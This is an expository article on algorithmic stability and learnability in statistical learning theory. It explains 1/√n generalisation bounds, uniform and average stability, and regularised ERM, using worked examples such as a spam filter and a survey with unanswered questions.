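# Algorithmic stability, learnability and the 1/√n rate

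## Training error, true error and sampling noise

A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one example in its training data barely changes what it learns. Algorithmic stability is a concept from statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well a predictor fitted to a limited sample will do on new data, and how many examples are needed to reach a given accuracy.

A learning algorithm can measure its mistakes only on the data it has. A spam filter that gets 2% of its training messages wrong may get 2% of tomorrow's messages wrong, or 20%. Guaranteed bounds on the gap between these error rates usually shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, and stability is one of the two main ways to prove them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) proved in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* that, in a very general setting, learning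 is possible exactly when there is a stable rule that comes close to minimising training error.

### A spam filter with four settings

A learning problem has a set of hypotheses H, an unknown probability distribution D over examples, and a loss f(h, z), which measures how badly hypothesis h does on example z. The range of the loss, M, is the difference between its largest and smallest possible values. In classification, an example is an input with its label, and the usual loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so M = 1. The learner sees a sample S of n independent draws from D.

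Take an invented mail service whose traffic looks like this:

| Links in the message | Share of all messages | Spam among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| One | 30% | 40% |
| Two or more | 20% | 80% |

The learner is not given these figures. It chooses one of four filters: flag everything, flag messages with at least one link, flag messages with at least two, or flag nothing.

The population risk F(h), or "true error", is the expected loss of h on a new example. The two-link filter lets through the spam that has no link or one link (5% and 12% of all messages) and wrongly flags another 4%, so its population risk is 0.21. The population risk is 0.27 for the one-link filter, and 0.33 and 0.67 for the other two.

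The empirical risk Fₛ(h) is the average loss of h on the sample. Suppose the developer collects 100 labelled messages, of which 28 have exactly one link, and by bad luck 15 of those 28 are spam. On this sample the one-link filter might make 20 mistakes and the two-link filter 22. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the rule that picks a hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk, then returns the one-link filter. Its generalisation gap, population risk minus empirical risk, is 0.27 − 0.20 = 0.07. Its excess risk, population risk minus the lowest population risk in the class, is 0.27 − 0.21 = 0.06. With 100 messages, the one-link filter makes fewer mistakes on the training data than the better two-link filter about one time in nine.

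The gap and the excess risk measure different things. A developer who flags everything without looking at any data has an expected gap of zero and an excess risk of 0.46. A simple identity connects the two. Write A(S) for the hypothesis that rule A returns on sample S, and h* for the best hypothesis in the class. Then

F(A(S)) − F(h*) = [F(A(S)) − Fₛ(A(S))] + [Fₛ(A(S)) − Fₛ(h*)] + [Fₛ(h*) − F(h*)].

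In the example, this equation becomes 0.06 = 0.07 − 0.02 + 0.01. The first bracket is the generalisation gap. Under ERM, the second is never positive. The third has mean zero over samples because h* does not depend on the sample. The expected excess risk of ERM is therefore at most its expected generalisation gap, which is why so much of the theory is about bounding this gap.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a problem learnable if there is a rule A and a single sequence ε(n), falling to zero, such that A's expected excess risk is at most ε(n) for every distribution D. Because the same sequence must work for every distribution, a rule that eventually succeeds on each one, but arbitrarily slowly on some, does not qualify.

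### Sampling error for one fixed predictor

Suppose the developer chooses the two-link filter before seeing any data and uses the sample only to estimate its error. The empirical risk is then an average of n independent losses. Variances of independent quantities add, so if one loss has standard deviation σ, the sum of n losses has standard deviation σ√n and their average has standard deviation σ/√n. If the loss has range M, σ is at most M/2. The sampling error, which is the random difference between the average and its expectation, is therefore at most of order M/√n.

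An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 turns this into a guarantee for any finite n:

P(|Fₛ(h) − F(h)| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/M²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for t gives a margin of M√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) (Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*). At 95% confidence, this margin is about 1.36·M/√n.

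| n | Standard deviation of the two-link filter's training error | Hoeffding margin, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.136 |
| 10,000 | 0.0041 | 0.0136 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00041 | 0.00136 |

Halving the margin takes four times as much data, and one more decimal place takes a hundred times as much. The developer needs 18,445 messages to know the filter's true error to within one percentage point, and 73,778 to know it to within half a point. The Hoeffding margin is wider than two standard deviations because it uses only the range of the loss and holds for every distribution. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved the 1963 bounds until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted some missing factors. No refinement can remove the square root, because by the central limit theorem the average fluctuates on the order of 1/√n.

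### The two-coin argument

Sampling error limits how precisely anyone can measure a predictor's true error. A separate limit applies to how well anyone can choose between predictors, and its proof does not use training error.

A coin lands heads with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. A learner sees n flips and must then bet on one side for all future flips. Betting on the wrong side gives an excess risk of 2ε. The expected number of heads in n flips differs by 2εn between the two cases, while the observed number fluctuates by about √n/2. The difference exceeds this fluctuation only when n is at least of order 1/ε².

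The lecture notes *ECE 543* (Hajek and Raginsky, 2019) give the exact version. If the two coins are equally likely, every decision procedure picks the wrong one with probability at least (1 − 4ε²)ⁿ/4. When ε = 1/(2√n), this bound becomes (1 − 1/n)ⁿ/4, which is about 0.09 for large n, and picking the wrong coin adds 2ε = 1/√n to the risk. For any procedure, the expected excess risk averaged over the two coins is therefore at least about 0.09/√n, so it must be at least that large for one of them.

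The true constant is a little under twice as big. *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (Kontorovich and Pinelis, 2016) computes it as 0.17, giving 0.17/√n in the limit of large n. The worst-case coin has ε of about 0.38/√n. It is close enough to fair that even the best procedure, betting on whichever side came up more often, picks the wrong side about 23% of the time, but biased enough for that mistake to add to the error.

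Choosing between the mail service's one-link and two-link filters is like working out which way such a coin is biased. The filters disagree only about messages with exactly one link, so the choice depends on whether spam makes up more or less than half of these messages. The true share is 40%, so ε = 0.1.

The worst-case coin changes with n. For any fixed coin, the chance of a wrong bet falls exponentially as n grows. With 10,000 messages, the one-link filter would need a fluctuation of eleven standard deviations to beat its rival on the training data, so ERM's excess risk on this traffic is practically zero. But by the lower bound, for every n there is some other traffic, closer to a tie, on which the learner's excess risk is still about 1/√n. Faster rates need assumptions that exclude such near-ties.

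### Predictors chosen by looking at the sample

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a predictor fixed before the sample is drawn. It does not apply to the predictor ERM returns, because ERM chooses that predictor after seeing the sample. Bousquet and colleagues explain that most samples are representative for each fixed predictor, but which samples are representative differs from one predictor to the next. On a given sample, some predictors have a training error below their true error, and an algorithm that selects for low training error will tend to choose them.

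Suppose 1,000 filters label messages by tossing a fair coin, so each has a population risk of 0.5. On 100 training messages, the best of them will make about 34 mistakes. Its empirical risk is then about 0.16 below its population risk, which exceeds the 0.136 margin that holds for a single filter. The extreme case is a predictor that stores the training labels and answers wrongly everywhere else. Its empirical risk is 0, and its population risk is 1 if inputs almost never repeat.

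One remedy is uniform convergence, which means that empirical risk is close to population risk for all hypotheses in the class simultaneously. It then no longer matters which one the algorithm picks. For a class of N hypotheses, uniform convergence follows from applying Hoeffding's inequality to each hypothesis and adding up the failure probabilities, which replaces ln(2/δ) in the margin with ln(2N/δ). Because N appears only inside the logarithm, the margin grows slowly with the size of the class. With n = 100 and 95% confidence, it goes from 0.136 for one filter to 0.230 for a thousand and 0.296 for a million.

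For infinite classes, the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces the count N. It is the largest number d of points that the class can label in every possible way. Filters that flag messages above some number of links have d = 1. Such filters can flag or pass any single message, but given two messages, no such filter flags the one with fewer links and passes the one with more. Straight-line boundaries in the plane have d = 3. A class of VC dimension d has a worst-case gap of order √(d/n), so ERM has excess risk of at most that order.

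The coin example shows that this is the right answer for classification. If a class can label d points in every possible way, a learner can face d separate coins with about n/d flips for each, and its excess error is then about √(d/n). Kontorovich and Pinelis show that, in the limit, the worst-case excess error of any rule is at least 0.17·√(d/n). If d can be arbitrarily large, the problem is not learnable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recall that finite VC dimension, uniform convergence and learnability are equivalent in binary classification.

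Its weakness is that it has to allow for hypotheses the algorithm would never return. For linear models the VC dimension matches the number of parameters, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the bound becomes useless once parameters outnumber examples. The bound doesn't apply at all to some methods, such as the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new point by a vote among the closest training points and has no class of bounded complexity.

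The other remedy is to control the algorithm. If replacing one training message with a fresh one hardly changes how the filter treats the message that was removed, then training on that message gave the filter little advantage on it. The filter's loss on its training messages must therefore be close to its loss on new ones. This argument relies only on how strongly the output depends on any single example, which is what stability measures, and not on the size of the class.

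### Three quantities of order 1/√n

Authors use "the 1/√n rate" for three different quantities, and several apparent contradictions in the literature come from mixing them up.

The sampling error of the training loss is of order M/√n even when there is no learning. Only more data or less variable losses reduce it.

The worst-case excess risk is the excess loss that no learning rule can avoid on the hardest distribution for a given sample size n. In classification it is of order √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class.

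The stability parameter γ is the most that the loss on any point can change when one training example is replaced. It is a property of the algorithm, and a designer can often set it. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, point out that for standard methods in convex learning problems, expected loss is lowest when γ is of order 1/√n. Reducing γ makes the algorithm more stable but also makes it fit the sample less well, and these two effects balance at 1/√n.

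All three can therefore be of order 1/√n in the same problem, but they can also change at different rates. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the two-link filter has γ = 0, yet its training error still fluctuates by 0.041 at n = 100. With ERM over the four filters, replacing one message can switch the choice between two nearly tied filters and turn a correct answer on a one-link message into a mistake. γ is a maximum over all samples, so it equals 1 however large n is, while the sampling error and the worst-case excess risk shrink like 1/√n.

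## Early stability bounds, 1978 to 2006

The first bounds based on stability were for the k-nearest-neighbour rule, to which VC bounds do not apply. With k = 1, every training point is its own nearest neighbour, so the rule can reproduce any labelling of any set of distinct points, and its VC dimension is infinite. For the same reason, its training error is zero however often it errs on new data.

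### Nearest neighbours and the leave-one-out estimate

Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, studied rules whose decision at a point depends only on the k nearest examples. They estimated the true error with the leave-one-out estimate, which is computed by removing each of the n examples in turn, training on the other n − 1, and testing on the removed example. They proved that for every such rule and every distribution, the mean squared difference between this estimate and the true error is at most A/n, where A depends only on k and the number of classes.

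*Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates* (Devroye and Wagner, 1979) bounds the mean squared error of the estimate by (0.25 + 6k)/n + 4k/n². For k = 1, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most about 2.5/√n, or 0.025 with 10,000 examples.

The bound works because a single stored example rarely affects the decision. Suppose one new message and n stored ones are drawn independently from the same distribution. By symmetry, each stored message has probability k/n of being among the k closest to the new one. Deleting a stored message can change the decision only if it was one of those k.

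Devroye and Wagner sharpened this bound for two classes. Deleting a voter can change the decision only if the vote is nearly tied, which has probability of order 1/√k even when the labels near the new message are as random as coin flips. The chance that deleting a given message changes the decision is therefore at most about 1.6√k/n. With n = 10,000 and k = 25, a given message has a 0.0025 chance of voting, and deleting it changes the decision with probability at most about 0.0008.

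They also proved bounds whose failure probability falls exponentially with n, using the geometric fact that in the plane at most six distinct points can share a nearest neighbour, but the constants are large. For k = 1 in the plane, the exponential bound requires about 4.1 million examples to guarantee the estimate to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, compared with about 12,500 for the older mean-square bound.

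Both bounds get worse as k grows. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, call this counter-intuitive for the mean-square version, because a decision seems more robust to noise when more points vote.

### Average stability equals the expected gap

These results depend on how much an example affects predictions at other points, whereas the generalisation gap depends on how much it affects the prediction at its own location. The two effects can be very different. Under the nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1, deleting a training message rarely changes the decision on a new message, but it can easily change the decision on the deleted message.

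Let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be the sample, z′ one more independent draw from D, and S′ the result of replacing zᵢ in S with z′. Assume that the output of the rule A does not depend on the order of the examples.

A has uniform stability γ if

|f(A(S), z) − f(A(S′), z)| ≤ γ

for every sample S, every position i, every replacement z′ and every test point z. This is a worst case, and the distribution D plays no part in it.

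The average stability of A under D is

E[f(A(S′), zᵢ) − f(A(S), zᵢ)],

where the expectation is over all n + 1 draws. It is the expected loss on zᵢ when zᵢ is absent from the training sample, minus the expected loss when it is present. The name comes from Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2005), in *Stability Results in Learning Theory*.

Average stability is exactly the expected generalisation gap. The proof takes three steps:

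1. The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example, so E[F(A(S))] = E[f(A(S), z′)].
2. zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from the same distribution, so exchanging their names does not change an expectation. The exchange turns S into S′ and gives E[f(A(S), z′)] = E[f(A(S′), zᵢ)].
3. The empirical risk averages the losses on the n training examples, which all have the same expectation because A ignores order. So E[Fₛ(A(S))] = E[f(A(S), zᵢ)].

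Subtracting the third line from the second gives the identity. It holds for hypothesis classes of any size, and it implies that a rule with uniform stability γ has an expected gap of at most γ.

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule has zero loss on zᵢ when zᵢ is in the sample, so its average stability equals its expected true error.

The two definitions can give very different values, as they do for a learner that sees an odd number n of fair coin flips and bets on the side that came up more often. Replacing one flip changes the bet only if the counts differ by one, which has probability of about 1.6/√n, and the replacement turns a flip from the majority side into its opposite, which has probability of about 1/4. The loss on the old flip then rises from 0 to 1, so the average stability is about 0.4/√n, or 0.04 for n = 101. This matches the gap between the learner's expected training error of 0.46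 and its true error of 0.5. The learner's uniform stability is 1 for every n, because there are always samples in which replacing one flip reverses the bet.

### The 2002 bound for uniformly stable algorithms

An expected gap near zero does not rule out a large gap on the one sample a developer has. Bousquet and Elisseeff showed that uniform stability also controls the fluctuations. Their tool was the bounded-differences inequality, which Colin McDiarmid published in 1989. If replacing any one of n independent inputs changes a quantity G by at most c, then

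P(G − E[G] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/(nc²)).

The n inputs can each shift G by c, but because they are independent, their effects add up to about c√n instead of cn.

Here G is the generalisation gap, F(A(S)) − Fₛ(A(S)). Replacing one example changes the population risk by at most γ. It changes the loss on each of the n − 1 remaining examples by at most γ too, and the replaced example itself can change the average by at most M/n. So c = 2γ + M/n. Setting the right-hand side of the inequality equal to δ, solving for t, and adding the expected gap of at most γ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

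F(A(S)) − Fₛ(A(S)) ≤ γ + γ√(2n ln(1/δ)) + M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Bousquet and Elisseeff define stability by deleting an example instead of replacing it, which changes the constants by a factor of two. For a rule that ignores its data, γ = 0 and only the last term remains. This is the one-sided Hoeffding margin for a fixed predictor. The middle term is the cost of learning, and it is √n times larger than γ. With M = 1 and 95% confidence, the whole bound comes to:

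| n | γ = 1/n | γ = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.377 | 2.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 2.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0037 | 2.45 |

When γ = 1/n, the bound shrinks at the same 1/√n rate as sampling error, with a constant of about 3.7. When γ = 1/√n, the bound never falls below 2.4, so it is useless to the developer, because a loss with range 1 cannot have a gap above 1. Yet the expected gap in that case is at most 1/√n, or 0.001 with a million examples.

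The main examples in the 2002 paper are regularised methods, including support vector machines and regularised least squares. They minimise the empirical risk plus a penalty such as (λ/2)‖h‖² on the size of the hypothesis. If the loss is convex with Lipschitz constant L, the curvature of the penalty limits how far the minimiser moves when one training example changes, and γ is at most 2L²/(λn).

For fixed λ, γ is therefore of order 1/n, as the bound requires. But a strong penalty stops the method from fitting the data, so a designer would normally reduce λ as the sample grows. With L = M = 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.06 for λ = 1, 0.50 for λ = 0.1 and 4.9 for λ = 0.01. The last value is λ = 1/√n, which makes γ of order 1/√n, the level that Feldman and Vondrák identify as best for expected loss in convex problems. The 2002 bound thus gives no useful guarantee at the level where one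 would be most useful, a problem that Feldman and Vondrák largely fixed in 2019. Bousquet and Elisseeff had noted that λ must be much larger than 1/√n, and suspected that a better dependence on λ was possible.

Another difficulty arises when a classifier outputs only labels. Its loss on a point is then 0 or 1, so γ must also be 0 or 1. If γ = 0, the rule always returns the same classifier, because replacing the n points one at a time can turn any sample into any other.

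Bousquet and Elisseeff avoided this by studying classifiers that threshold a real-valued score. They replaced the 0–1 loss with a ramp loss, which is 1 when the score has the wrong sign and falls linearly to 0 as the size of a correctly signed score grows from 0 to a width w. If replacing one training example changes every score by at most s, the ramp loss changes by at most s/w. The ramp loss is never below the 0–1 loss, so an upper bound on it also bounds the error rate. However, correct answers with scores within w of zero add to the training error.

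### Weaker definitions that admit ERM

ERM has no useful uniform stability even over the four spam filters, so several authors looked for weaker conditions that it could meet.

*Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation* (Kearns and Ron, 1997; journal version 1999) proposed error stability, which requires only that deleting an example rarely changes the true error of the returned hypothesis by much. The hypothesis itself may change completely, as when ERM switches between two very different filters with almost equal error.

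Kearns and Ron proved that for ERM over a class of VC dimension d, the leave-one-out estimate is, with probability 1 − δ, within order √((d/n) log(n/d))/δ of the true error. They called this a "sanity-check" bound because it guarantees only that leave-one-out is not a much worse estimate than training error in the worst case. With d = 1, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, their explicit bound is above 8.

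Some dependence on 1/δ is unavoidable, as another example from Kearns and Ron shows. The labels are fair coin flips and the rule predicts the majority label, so its true error is 1/2. If the sample splits evenly, deleting any example leaves a majority for the opposite label. The rule then mislabels every held-out example, and the leave-one-out estimate is 1. With 100 examples, an even split occurs about 8% of the time.

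Error stability cannot replace uniform convergence in these proofs, because Kearns and Ron derive the error stability of ERM from uniform convergence, which puts the true error close to the minimum both before and after the deletion. Error stability also does not bound the generalisation gap. If inputs never repeat, a predictor that stores its training labels and gives one fixed answer everywhere else has perfect error stability, yet its training error is always zero. Kutin and Niyogi (2013) show this with a slightly smoothed version of the predictor in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, which dates from 2002.

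Their own condition, training stability, has two parts, which must hold for most samples and replacements but not for all:

- the loss on the example being swapped changes little;
- the average loss on the n − 1 examples that the two samples share changes little.

The first part keeps the expected gap small, by the identity above. The two parts together also control the gap's fluctuations, by an extended bounded-differences inequality that allows rare large jumps.

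One of their examples is a rule that separates numbers labelled negative from numbers labelled positive when some cut-off on the line classifies them all correctly. It places its own cut-off between the highest negative and the lowest positive, at a position that depends on the average of all the inputs. Replacing one training example almost always moves the cut-off slightly, which changes the predicted label of any point between the old and new cut-offs, so the largest change in loss is 1. But training examples seldom fall in that narrow interval, so the rule is training stable.

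The bound under the weaker condition has large constants. If the changes are at most 1/n outside an exponentially rare set of samples, and M = 1, the margin at 95% confidence is about 159/√n for large n, which is below 1 only with more than 25,000 examples.

### Necessary, where uniform convergence already decides

All the bounds so far show that stability implies a small generalisation gap. Kutin and Niyogi also proved a converse for classification problems in which some hypothesis in the class makes no mistakes. In these problems, ERM is training stable for every distribution, with an exponentially small failure probability, exactly when the VC dimension is finite. This equivalence is close to a restatement, because ERM has zero training error here, so its generalisation gap equals its true error and, by the identity, so does its average stability.

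Rakhlin and colleagues dropped the assumption of a perfect hypothesis. They proved that the gap of ERM tends to zero in probability exactly when its average stability tends to zero. For a general rule this would be false, because large positive and negative gaps could cancel in the average. ERM rarely has a large negative gap. Its empirical risk is at most that of the best hypothesis h*, and its population risk is at least that of h*, so

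F(A(S)) − Fₛ(A(S)) ≥ F(h*) − Fₛ(h*).

The right-hand side is the sampling error of one fixed predictor, which Hoeffding's inequality bounds at order M/√n. Therefore, if the mean gap is near zero, the gap is near zero on most samples. Rakhlin and colleagues add that, because of this sampling error, their argument cannot give a rate faster than 1/√n without further assumptions.

In 2006, Sayan Mukherjee and colleagues connected stability to learnability. They showed that in binary classification, a class is learnable exactly when ERM over it is stable. Stability here means that, as the sample grows, deleting an example changes the loss on that example by a vanishing amount, on all but a vanishing share of samples, at a rate that holds for every distribution. *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* (Villa, Rosasco and Poggio, 2013) describes the theorem and its proof.

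An argument about ERM shows that stability is sufficient for learnability. The proof that it is necessary is indirect: it uses the equivalence of learnability and uniform convergence in binary classification, then shows that uniform convergence makes ERM stable. The argument extends to bounded regression with squared or absolute loss, where a similar dimension replaces the VC dimension. Villa and colleagues leave open whether there is a more direct proof that learnability implies stability, and whether the result holds for more general losses.

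The necessity theorems therefore covered only problems in which learnability is equivalent to uniform convergence. Vapnik had shown that this equivalence does not hold for every learning problem. His example starts with a class so rich that uniform convergence fails, and adds one hypothesis that has a lower loss than all the others on every example. ERM always returns the added hypothesis, so its γ and excess risk are both zero, even though uniform convergence still fails. Vapnik treated such cases as trivial and introduced a stricter definition of consistency to exclude them. The results of 2005 and 2006 did not settle whether a problem without such a dominant hypothesis could be learnable when uniform convergence fails, and if so, whether a stable rule would have to exist for it.

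## A learnable problem on which ERM fails, 2009 to 2026

A problem can be learnable without uniform convergence and without a dominant hypothesis. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues published an example in *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2009) and developed it further in their 2010 paper. ERM fails on it no matter how large the sample is. A small change that makes ERM stable solves the problem with excess risk of order 1/√n.

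The example belongs to stochastic convex optimisation. A hypothesis h is now a vector (a finite or infinite list of numbers), and its norm ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The loss is convex in h, so the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The loss also has Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving h by a distance r changes the loss by at most Lr. The hypothesis set is convex, and every h in it has norm at most B.

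ERM works for many standard methods of this type. If the loss depends on h only through a linear score, as in support vector machines, uniform convergence holds with a gap of order 1/√n in any number of dimensions. The 2009 paper also proves that for any Lipschitz loss in d dimensions, the gap is at most of order LB√(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. A counterexample therefore needs a loss that is not a function of a linear score and a number of dimensions large compared with the sample size.

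### A survey with unanswered questions

Suppose a researcher wants to find a typical set of answers to a survey of d questions, but each respondent answers only some of them. Let x be a respondent's full list of answers, and let α[i] be 1 if the respondent answers question i and 0 otherwise. The loss of a guess h is its distance from x, counting only the answered questions:

f(h, (x, α)) = √( Σᵢ α[i]·(h[i] − x[i])² ).

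This loss is convex in h and has L = 1. The researcher considers guesses of norm at most 1, so B = 1.

Now suppose every respondent's true answer to every question is 0, and a separate fair coin flip decides whether each respondent answers each question. The best guess is h = 0, which has a population risk of 0. The researcher does not know this and has only the n completed forms.

The chance that none of the n respondents answers a given question is 2⁻ⁿ. If there are 2ⁿ questions, the chance that at least one goes unanswered is 1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ), which is always above 0.63. Let question j be unanswered, and let eⱼ be the guess with 1 for question j and 0 for all others. The loss of eⱼ is 0 on every form in the sample, so eⱼ minimises the empirical risk. But a new respondent answers question j with probability 1/2, and the loss is then 1, so the population risk of eⱼ is 1/2.

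With ten respondents, 1,024 questions are enough to make an unanswered question likely. With 20 respondents and the same questions, the chance drops to about 0.1%. The infinite-dimensional version of the survey has infinitely many questions, and some question goes unanswered with probability 1 for every n, so ERM fails on this single problem at all sample sizes.

The failure shows up as instability. One version of ERM returns eⱼ for the first unanswered question j, so its loss on a form in the sample is always 0. If the researcher replaces that form with a new one and reruns the rule, the result no longer depends on the old form, so the loss on the old form is 1 with probability 1/2. The average stability is therefore 1/2 for every n, which equals the expected generalisation gap. Whenever the new respondent answers question j, the rule picks a different unanswered question, and the guess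 moves a distance of √2.

The problem is nevertheless learnable. An online algorithm that Zinkevich published in 2003 takes the examples one at a time and adjusts its hypothesis after each, so every hypothesis is tested on an example that has not yet influenced it. The average of these hypotheses has excess risk of order LB/√n for every distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues traced the difference between this method and minimisation over the whole sample to regularisation rather than to online processing.

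### A unique minimiser that is still bad

One objection to the example is that h = 0 also has zero empirical risk, so ERM fails only if it breaks ties badly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answered this by adding a small term to the loss of the infinite survey:

0.01 · Σᵢ 2⁻ⁱ (h[i] − 1)².

The extra term penalises values far from 1 on every question, with a weight that halves from one question to the next. It makes the loss strictly convex, so the empirical risk has exactly one minimiser.

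This minimiser is awkward to find explicitly, but only its norm matters for the proof. If h may have any norm, the best value of h[j] on an unanswered question j is exactly 1, because only the extra term depends on h[j]. The unconstrained minimiser therefore has norm at least 1. Since the empirical risk is convex, the minimiser among guesses of norm at most 1 must then have norm exactly 1.

For any h of norm 1, the sum Σᵢ α[i]h[i]² lies between 0 and 1, so its square root is at least as large as the sum. The sum has expectation 1/2, because each α[i] is 1 half the time. The unique minimiser therefore has population risk at least 1/2, while h = 0 has risk 0.01. Neither a tie-breaking rule nor more data can bring the risk of ERM below 1/2.

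### How a penalty makes ERM stable

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the difficulty to a nearly flat valley: a small change in one term of the average can move the lowest point a long way along the valley floor. Curvature prevents this. Regularised ERM minimises

G(h) = Fₛ(h) + (λ/2)‖h‖².

The penalty makes G strongly convex, with parameter λ. Let ĥ be its minimiser. Replace one example zᵢ with z′, call the new objective G′ and its minimiser ĥ′, and write r for the distance ‖ĥ′ − ĥ‖. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues bound r by comparing how much G must rise between the two minimisers with how much it can rise:

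1. ĥ is the lowest point of a strongly convex function, so G(ĥ′) − G(ĥ) ≥ (λ/2)r².
2. G and G′ differ in only one of the n losses. Therefore G(ĥ′) − G(ĥ) = [f(ĥ′, zᵢ) − f(ĥ, zᵢ)]/n + [f(ĥ, z′) − f(ĥ′, z′)]/n + [G′(ĥ′) − G′(ĥ)].
3. The last bracket is at most 0, because ĥ′ minimises G′. By the Lipschitz condition, each of the other two brackets is at most Lr. The whole right-hand side is therefore at most 2Lr/n.
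4. Combining the two bounds gives (λ/2)r² ≤ 2Lr/n, so r ≤ 4L/(λn).
5. Moving the hypothesis by r changes the loss on any point by at most Lr, so γ ≤ 4L²/(λn).

This argument does not depend on the number of dimensions. Using the curvature of G′ in step 3 as well would halve both bounds and give the 2L²/(λn) that appeared earlier for regularised methods.

Stability controls the generalisation gap, but the penalty also introduces a bias towards small h. To bound the excess risk, compare ĥ with the best hypothesis h*. Since ĥ minimises G, its empirical risk is at most Fₛ(h*) + (λ/2)‖h*‖², which has expectation at most F(h*) + λB²/2. The expected population risk of ĥ exceeds its expected empirical risk by at most γ. Hence

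expected excess risk ≤ λB²/2 + 4L²/(λn).

The first term grows with λ and the second shrinks. They are equal at λ = 2√2·L/(B√n), where each is √2·LB/√n, and the bound is about 2.83·LB/√n. With L = B = 1 and 10,000 examples, it works out as follows:

| λ | Bias, λB²/2 | Stability, 4L²/(λn) | Bound on expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.5004 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.054 |
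| 0.0283 | 0.0141 | 0.0141 | 0.028 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.4 | 0.4005 |

At the best λ, replacing one of the 10,000 examples moves the minimiser by at most 0.0141. The designer does not need the exact λ, because a value three times too large or too small still gives a bound below 0.05.

Here γ is of order 1/√n, which is too large for Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 bound to be useful. To get a guarantee for a single sample, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used Markov's inequality and a larger λ to obtain a margin of about 4LB/√(δn), where δ is the failure probability. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.18, more than six times the expected value. They suspected that ln(1/δ) could replace 1/δ.

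No rule can improve on the order LB/√n in the worst case, because stochastic convex optimisation includes the two-coin problem. Let h be a number between −B and B, let each example be a coin flip z = ±1, and let the loss be −Lzh. Choosing the sign of h means betting on one side of the coin, and choosing its size is like betting on each side with some probability. *Regularization and Stability* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the textbook form of the positive result, that every problem with a convex Lipschitz loss and a bounded hypothesis set is learnable.

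In the survey, the penalty directly shrinks the guess for each unanswered question j to 0.02·2⁻ʲ/(0.02·2⁻ʲ + λ), whereas plain ERM would guess 1 if the norm were unrestricted. With λ = 0.0283, the regularised guess is below 0.001 from the tenth question onwards.

### Why restricting the norm is not enough

The common explanation of regularisation, that it shrinks the hypothesis class, cannot explain the result above. In that explanation, a penalty on ‖h‖ acts like a limit on ‖h‖, and a class of small-norm predictors is simple enough for uniform convergence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the standard theory explains the penalty in support vector machines this way.

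In the survey without the small extra term, uniform convergence fails even when the loss includes the penalty. For an unanswered question j and a number t between 0 and 1, the guess t·eⱼ has an empirical risk of λt²/2 and a population risk of t/2 + λt²/2, so the gap is t/2. At t = 1 the gap is 1/2 for every sample size. Uniform convergence also fails near the optimum, because guesses with small t are close to h = 0 and their gaps do not shrink as n grows. The regularised rule succeeds because it never returns these guesses.

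Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit ‖h‖ ≤ r also fails, because no single r works for both of the following populations. In population A, every true answer is 0. ERM under the limit may return r·eⱼ for some unanswered question j, with an excess risk of r/2. In population B, the true answer to question 1 is always 1 and every other true answer is 0. A guess of norm at most r misses the answer to question 1 by at least 1 − r, and half of all respondents answer that question, so the excess risk is at least (1 − r)/2. Since r/2 and (1 − r)/2 add up to 1/2, one of them is at least 1/4. For any r fixed in advance, the excess risk can therefore be 1/4 or more on one of the two populations.

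The same λ works for both populations. In A, the regularised rule returns 0. In B, moving the first coordinate towards 1 lowers the empirical risk at a rate equal to the share of respondents who answered question 1, about 1/2, while the penalty raises the objective at a rate of at most λ. Since λ = 0.0283, the rule returns e₁, which is correct. The data can easily outweigh the penalty on a question that respondents answered, but the penalty alone determines the coordinate for a question nobody answered.

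### Vapnik's theorem on strict consistency

These examples seem to contradict a theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which lecture slides from the Grupo Inteligencia Computacional at the University of the Basque Country date to 1989. Under the theorem, ERM is consistent in Vapnik's strict sense if and only if uniform convergence holds. Yet the stability argument shows that ERM succeeds on the penalised survey loss, even though uniform convergence fails.

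To exclude problems with a dominant hypothesis, Vapnik defined strict consistency, which requires ERM to keep working after the good hypotheses are removed. Formally, for every threshold c, the lowest empirical risk among hypotheses with F(h) ≥ c must converge in probability to the lowest population risk among them. His theorem states that strict consistency is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence, in which the largest value of F(h) − Fₛ(h) over the class tends to zero.

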